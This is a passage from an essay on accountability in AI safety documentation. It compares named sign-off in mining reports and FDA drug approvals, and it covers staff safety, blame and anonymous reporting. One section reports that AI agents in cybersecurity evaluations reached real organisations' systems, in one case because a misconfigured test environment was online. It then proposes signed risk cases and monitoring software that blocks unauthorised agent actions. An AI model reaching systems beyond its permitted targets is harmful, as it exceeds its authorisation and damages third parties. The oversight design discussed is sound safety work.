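Canadian mining has a similar dispute over what a technical report must include. A report now has to cover "material" information, roughly what would matter to an investor. Regulators want to replace "material" with "relevant" because they don't expect a geologist to judge what would move a share price. PDAC, an association of Canadian prospectors and mining companies, objects that the new word is undefined, would greatly increase disclosure and would leave regulators to decide what counts. It quotes an earlier taskforce's view that "regulation has to be realistic to be effective". An AI developer could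 avoid part of this dispute by letting the expert describe everything relevant to a test and making the approver responsible for identifying the claims on which the decision depends.

### Signing before a dangerous test

A claim-level record describes a test that has already happened. Raftari proposes that people also sign a "risk case" before a high-risk test begins. The proposal responds to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, the instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet.

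Under the proposal, the developer names a program owner and the evaluator names an owner for the test environment. A security lead checks that the environment is sealed and has the authority to stop the test. An incident lead handles notification, evidence and repairs if something goes wrong. In a small team, one person may hold several of these roles.

The authorisation record for the test specifies the model version, permitted targets, available tools and passwords, network connections, duration, monitoring and conditions for stopping. Before the test, the owners sign the risk case and independently test the boundary it describes. During the test, separate software checks the agent's important actions against the signed permissions and can block those actions. After an incident, testing resumes only when the responsible team has tested the correction and approved the restart.

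The boundary test has much the same purpose as a geologist's site visit. If an owner signs "the agent cannot reach the internet", somebody can check that claim the same afternoon by trying to connect, whereas "this test is safe" would be much harder to check. The owners also sign before they know how the test will turn out, and Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability tends to work best when it starts early.

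Raftari notes that approval can become a formality, especially when an AI agent recommends an action and a person routinely confirms it. One suggested remedy is to plant improper requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. A developer could add 20 requests that list a real company's server as a target. If the reviewer approved 12 of them, that reviewer's other signatures would be weak evidence that the requests had been checked. The same method would work on claim 4, where the developer could alter a few grades and see whether Pruitt noticed.

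Raftari acknowledges that the proposal is untested. It includes seven hypotheses for future experiments, about network controls, monitoring and stopping rules, among other things, but none would isolate the effect of having named owners sign. Researchers could measure that effect by giving two groups the same technical controls and flawed test plans, asking for a personal signature in only one group, and comparing how many flaws each group found.

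## Objections to naming people, and how drug regulators handle them

A Canadian geologist responsible for part of a mining report has to sign for it. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, lets employees keep their names off its published list of the people who took part in a decision. Congress gave them that choice in a 2007 law that also requires the agency to publish its internal disagreements.

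### What the FDA publishes

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has 30 days to publish its file on the decision, under section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* (2011). The file must include:

- the agency's own reviews of the application;
- a summary of what each discipline concluded, with any disagreements within the team, how the agency resolved them, and an explanation of any refusal to concur;
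- a decision document from the responsible directors, who must write a separate review if they disagree with the summary;
- the name of each employee who took part in the decision to approve the drug and consents to appear.

A final scientific review counts as the reviewer's own work, and managers may not alter it. A director who disagrees has to write a second document, so readers can compare the two.

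The lists of names are much less informative than the reviews. FDA's *Officer/Employee List* for one early application has 16 names, and the list for a drug approved in 2023 has at least 25. Neither shows what each person worked on or how many people declined to be named. But the reviews in a file are usually signed, so a reader can often identify the statistician from them.

For Korlym, a treatment for Cushing's syndrome (application 202107), the FDA printed only "No Officers/Employees consented to be identified." The agency gave no reason, but Korlym's active ingredient is mifepristone, which doctors also use for abortions. In 2006 a federal appeals court had let the FDA withhold the names of people who worked on the approval of mifepristone as an abortion drug, because of the risk of violence.

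### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Patients' muscle cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects the cells from damage. Patients usually die before 40. In 2015 Sarepta Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen, a drug it hoped would help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

The company could get "accelerated approval" by showing that the drug changed a laboratory measurement and that this change was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as being able to walk for longer. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist, describes the evidence and the dispute over it.

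The first trial had 12 patients. In 2013 researchers reported a large rise in the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin, but the results were much weaker when three pathologists reread the images without knowing when each sample was taken. After 180 weeks, 17.4% of fibres contained some dystrophin, however little, up from 1.1%. The total amount of dystrophin rose by only 0.93% of the normal level. In a second trial, the rise was between 0.22% and 0.32%.

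Ellis Unger, who directed the office reviewing the drug, did not think such a small rise was reasonably likely to help patients. He wrote in his appeal, an internal FDA memo, that the review team had unanimously opposed approval and that the statisticians and pharmacologists agreed. An outside advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She accepted that the first trial had serious flaws, but did not want to hold them "against the patients". She told the advisers that the FDA worried a great deal about approving ineffective drugs but often gave little thought to rejecting effective ones. No earlier drug had raised dystrophin, so nobody knew how much was enough.

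Unger appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. A board chaired by Borio found that Woodcock's centre had considered all the relevant evidence and given Unger a fair hearing. It did not recommend sending the case back, but encouraged Califf to review the science or ask a panel of experts to do so. Califf found major flaws in the trials, according to BioPharma Dive. He still deferred to Woodcock, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reported that Borio objected that Califf's draft decision had played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

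The file showed outsiders how small the effect was, which offices thought it too small and who had the authority to overrule them. It also showed that Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014, before Sarepta applied, and had brought reviewers to six to twelve meetings with patient groups. Nobody could have learned this from the trial data, even if Sarepta had published all of it. Within weeks the insurer Anthem declined to pay for the drug because it saw no proof that patients benefited.

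Outsiders had also challenged a reviewer by name before the file appeared. Ronald Farkas had argued at the advisers' public meeting that two dystrophin results were inconsistent, because 25–50% of fibres were positive but the total amount of dystrophin was only 0.93% of normal. A letter on UCLA's website (2016) disputed this. Both figures could be right if each positive fibre contained about 2–4% of the normal amount, though that would hardly show that the drug helped. The critics needed to know exactly what Farkas had claimed, and because he was named, they knew whom to ask.

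The dispute was hard on the staff. The FDA received letters that were vulgar and abusive to the reviewers. One member of the review team, who spoke to Borio's board only on condition of anonymity, said at least two colleagues had left or were leaving after the internal process and outside pressure. Pink Sheet reported speculation about whether a key reviewer's departure was connected. Unger kept his job and went on criticising the decision in public, as Citeline's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* reported.

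The FDA's use of names also changed during the review. Its *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (December 2015) came from two offices, with no individuals named. The version four months later (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016) came from four named officials, including Unger.

### Aducanumab

Billy Dunn, the first official named on that memo, later backed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA's statisticians opposed. Biogen had tested the drug, an antibody that removes amyloid plaques from the brain, in two nearly identical trials, each with about 1,640 patients. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did no better than placebo.

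Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, thought the FDA had no good reason to believe the successful trial and discount the failed one. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The Office of Biostatistics still opposed approval the following spring. Dunn and Peter Stein, the head of the Office of New Drugs, supported accelerated approval on a different argument, that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then ran the drug centre, agreed, and the FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021. The advisers had not voted on the plaque argument, and three of them resigned.

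Doctors and insurers could learn from the published file that the statisticians had never withdrawn their objection, and read Massie's reasons. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug mainly to patients in clinical trials. The trial results would have supported that decision even if nobody had known Massie's name.

The file was less useful for understanding how the FDA had worked with Biogen. Two congressional committees reported in December 2022 that the agency and the company had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email discussions in a year, and that the agency had not kept proper records of all their contacts. The committees could demand internal documents, which an ordinary reader can't do.

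Because both files named Dunn, readers could compare his positions on two drugs that had weak evidence. The cases differed enough that he may have been right both times, but readers could not have asked him why his positions differed if they had known only that "the FDA" had decided.

### Who has a name in recent files

In a 2026 memo on Tzield, a diabetes drug, the FDA named three senior officials who had attended a briefing that February: Marty Makary, then the commissioner; Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre; and Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics centre. The scientists who briefed them appear only as "the review team". The team thought Tzield's effect on a marker of insulin production was enough for accelerated approval.

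Høeg disagreed with the staff and was reportedly worried about cancer and a viral infection, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. BioCentury (2026) reported that her successor, Michael Davis, documented how she had repeatedly overruled career staff to block an approval without recording the evidence for her decisions. Høeg had lost her post by then, and Davis's account should be read with that in mind.

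Makary had told CNBC that every decision to accept or reject a drug during his tenure had followed the primary review team's recommendation. Sanofi, which makes Tzield, said that week that its application was still pending, so his statement may have been literally true of that drug. After Høeg left, the FDA (2026) approved the new use and quoted a division official, Mahtab Niyyati, by name in its announcement.

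Naming the leaders but not the reviewers draws attention to the people with power. But a reader could not tell from the memo which specialist to ask why the team was less worried about cancer than Høeg was. Other documents in an approval file often name the reviewers, and one memo isn't enough to show what the FDA usually does.

### Threats to staff

People who publicly answer for a company's most dangerous products may become targets for people who hate the company. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after learning of a threat to its employees from a man previously associated with an activist group. It advised staff to take off their badges when leaving the building. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters, where police arrested him. Prosecutors said he was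 carrying a document with the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% reported death threats. The rate is probably much lower among people named in a technical document, because these scientists had appeared in public and chosen to answer the survey.

Listing people's names beside their tasks also creates a security risk. If a system card identified the employee who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons, a spy or hacker would know whom to approach.

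None of this shows that attackers have used system cards to identify targets, but they have had little opportunity because few cards name individuals. Altman would be well known even if OpenAI published no safety documents. The risk is therefore a weak reason to withhold the name of a chief executive who approves a release, but a much stronger reason to withhold the name of an evaluator who is unknown outside the field.

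The best reply is that most uses of a name don't require publishing it, as with the mining-style record for an AI claim. When staff agree to publication, the company should ask them again for each document, because nobody can withdraw a name from the internet once people have copied it.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how people can blame a human for the behaviour of an automated system that person had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

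One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Their mistake made the accident worse, but other people had designed the panel and trained the operators.

AI companies could easily put evaluators in the same position. Suppose a developer makes one employee responsible for 10,000 grades that a model assigned, and gives that employee one day to check them. At one minute per grade, the employee could check fewer than 500. If an error among the rest led to a dangerous release, the employee's name would be on the record, while the manager who set the one-day limit might not appear in it.

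Aviation has a partial answer in "just culture". Under European rules, this means not punishing pilots, controllers and other staff for actions that match their experience and training, while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea, recommended asking whether a similarly qualified colleague would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual is unlikely to prevent further errors.

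This is compatible with Thompson's warning that an excuse available to everybody leaves nobody responsible, as long as investigators go on to ask who created the circumstances. Any employee given a day to check 10,000 grades would have missed most of the errors, so the investigators should question whoever set the deadline.

A developer could make that easier by recording the limits on each person's work alongside their name: how much time they had, what they could see, whether they could stop the release, and whether they had asked for more. An entry such as "checked 480 of 10,000 grades, the most possible in the day allowed" would give the employee a defence and let the approver see how weak the check was. The developer should name the approver too, since naming only evaluators would direct all the blame downwards. This approach can't guarantee fairness, because journalists and angry customers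 may ignore the limits.

### Whether names make people less candid

An employee who expects blame may write "the results do not fully exclude some benefit to users" when they mean "this trial was too small". The vaguer sentence is safer for the writer, but the approver may miss the warning. Or the employee may raise the doubt in conversation and leave it out of the document.

Experiments on scientific peer review offer fairly direct evidence about the effects of naming people. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ* in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked some reviewers to reveal their names to authors. The quality of their reviews did not change significantly, but 35% of those asked declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. In a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* the following year, signed reviews were better and more polite, but also more likely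 to recommend publication. Some reviewers may have been reluctant to criticise colleagues openly.

The committee that sets American interest rates provides evidence both for and against naming people. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared how new and experienced members spoke before and after the change. New members, who had the most to prove, brought more data to meetings but engaged less in debate. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably somewhat outweighed the harm from conformity.

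People do seem to report mistakes more readily when they are protected. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment, its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality can't explain the whole increase.

The FDA's experience suggests that people's willingness to be named also depends on the subject. They may sign a criticism of the evidence but not of a manager's behaviour. Unger and his colleagues criticised the eteplirsen evidence bluntly in documents they knew the agency would publish, whereas the reviewer who asked Borio's board for anonymity was describing how a powerful manager had behaved. Ulrich and Lurie (2025), in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, similarly promised anonymity to the 38 experts they interviewed about the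 agency's secrecy.

Publishing a document can also improve candour without naming anyone. When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and until 2025 it normally kept these letters confidential. A 2015 study by Lurie and other FDA researchers found that 32 of 61 letters had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, but companies had publicly mentioned only 19 of those requests. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 letters. Analysts said in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies had become more forthcoming because investors could now compare their statements with the letters. Nobody has formally measured the change, and it may not last, because in November 2026 the agency appeared to have stopped publishing the letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program,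 complete response letter disclosures*).

Fear of lawsuits could also keep people from writing down their doubts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation can reduce a developer's liability by showing that it took care. The paper cites research on nuclear companies involving judges, lawyers and insurers. It also describes how officials in Japan followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster. Even if a record of doubts helps a company in court, the employee who wrote it could still lose a promotion.

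### What each remedy keeps and loses

A developer could respond to these objections in several ways without giving up names entirely. The table compares four such responses by the purposes a name can serve.

| Remedy | Someone to ask | Competence and conflicts of interest | Reason to be careful | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only senior approvers | About the decision, but not always the method | Readers can judge the approver only | Strongest for the approver | Can fall on the person with power |
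| Name people who consent | Only those who agree | Readers see an incomplete and perhaps unrepresentative list | Weak if people can withdraw at the end | Possible inside the company for everyone |
| Give names to a regulator or board | The regulator or board can ask, but the public can't | The regulator or board can check | Depends on whether anyone asks | Possible if the body has the power |
| Publish dissent without names | Nobody, unless someone can pass on questions | Readers can't judge the dissenter | The authors have to expect public criticism | No help in identifying who is at fault |

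Naming senior approvers works best when the dispute is about a decision, as it was with eteplirsen. It works less well for questions about method. Woodcock, for example, could explain why she accepted a small rise in dystrophin, but she had not tested the samples herself. Nor does it answer the philosophical objection that nobody can vouch for every judgement in a large project, although an approver can at least say which judgements they relied on.

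Asking for consent before naming people protects them, because they know their own risks better than their employer does. But some may refuse because they doubt the result and others because they fear harassment, and readers can't tell which. A developer could ask for consent before the results are in, publish the number who declined, and tell the board about anyone who withdrew after seeing the text. Junior employees may not feel free to refuse, so someone other than their manager should ask. Approvers, however, could reasonably be required to accept publicity as a condition of the job.

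Disclosing names confidentially to a regulator or board serves most of the purpose of naming people, provided that the regulator or board asks questions. The Nimrod safety case shows that a record of responsibility achieves little if nobody uses it. Giving the names to a board also helps little if the board will not act against the executives who approved the document.

Publishing dissent without names preserves the reasons for a disagreement, which is often what a reader needs most. A system card could include the sentence "One specialist thought 80 participants were too few to support this claim," followed by the reply. The drafter might soften the objection, so the developer should adopt the FDA's rule that managers can't alter a finished review. Colleagues may also be able to identify an unnamed dissenter. If a team has only one statistician, everyone on it will know who objected to the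 sample size.

### Anonymous reports and named authors

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 the company posted updated rules on these reports and on retaliation, which expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations. Asking informally could help an analyst who thinks the company has drawn too strong a conclusion from a small trial but doesn't know whether that breaks the policy.

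In an earlier version of the system, employees used an outside company's platform, which they could reach from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. Each employee received a random password for logging back in to add information and answer questions, so an investigator could question them without knowing who they were.

A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked whether employees could also report anonymously to governments. California's SB 53 later addressed part of this question. Since January 2026, it has protected employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the state's Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

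Staff who don't trust official channels may go to journalists instead. According to RAPS, unnamed FDA officials told the Associated Press that the fast-track programme that included Tzield might be illegal and that reviewers could skip important steps. Høeg complained to Demasi in *FDA official Tracy Høeg fired after refusing to resign* that leaks had made it hard to trust colleagues. The unnamed officials alerted the public to a possible problem, but the people they accused had no formally recorded complaint to answer.

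A company can name the people who wrote its safety documents and still protect the identity of someone who reports a problem. An author who writes "the model gives no significant help with task X" wants readers to rely on the claim, so readers need a way to ask how the author reached it. When an anonymous colleague writes "six people who had the model dropped out, and the analyst counted them as failures", readers can check the objection against the trial data without knowing who made it.

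Anonymity is harder to defend when an employee's report is itself the evidence. If an employee says the approver told staff to leave out participants who dropped out, an investigator can't check that claim from the trial data. The investigator would need to know how the employee heard the instruction and whether anyone else was there, and the approver deserves a chance to reply.

American aviation gives the name of someone who reports a safety problem only to the people who need it. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator but can't punish the people who report. NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. Reports of accidents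 and crimes don't get this protection. An AI developer could use an outside body in the same way to handle objections. The safety document would name its authors, but only the person investigating an objection would know who made it.
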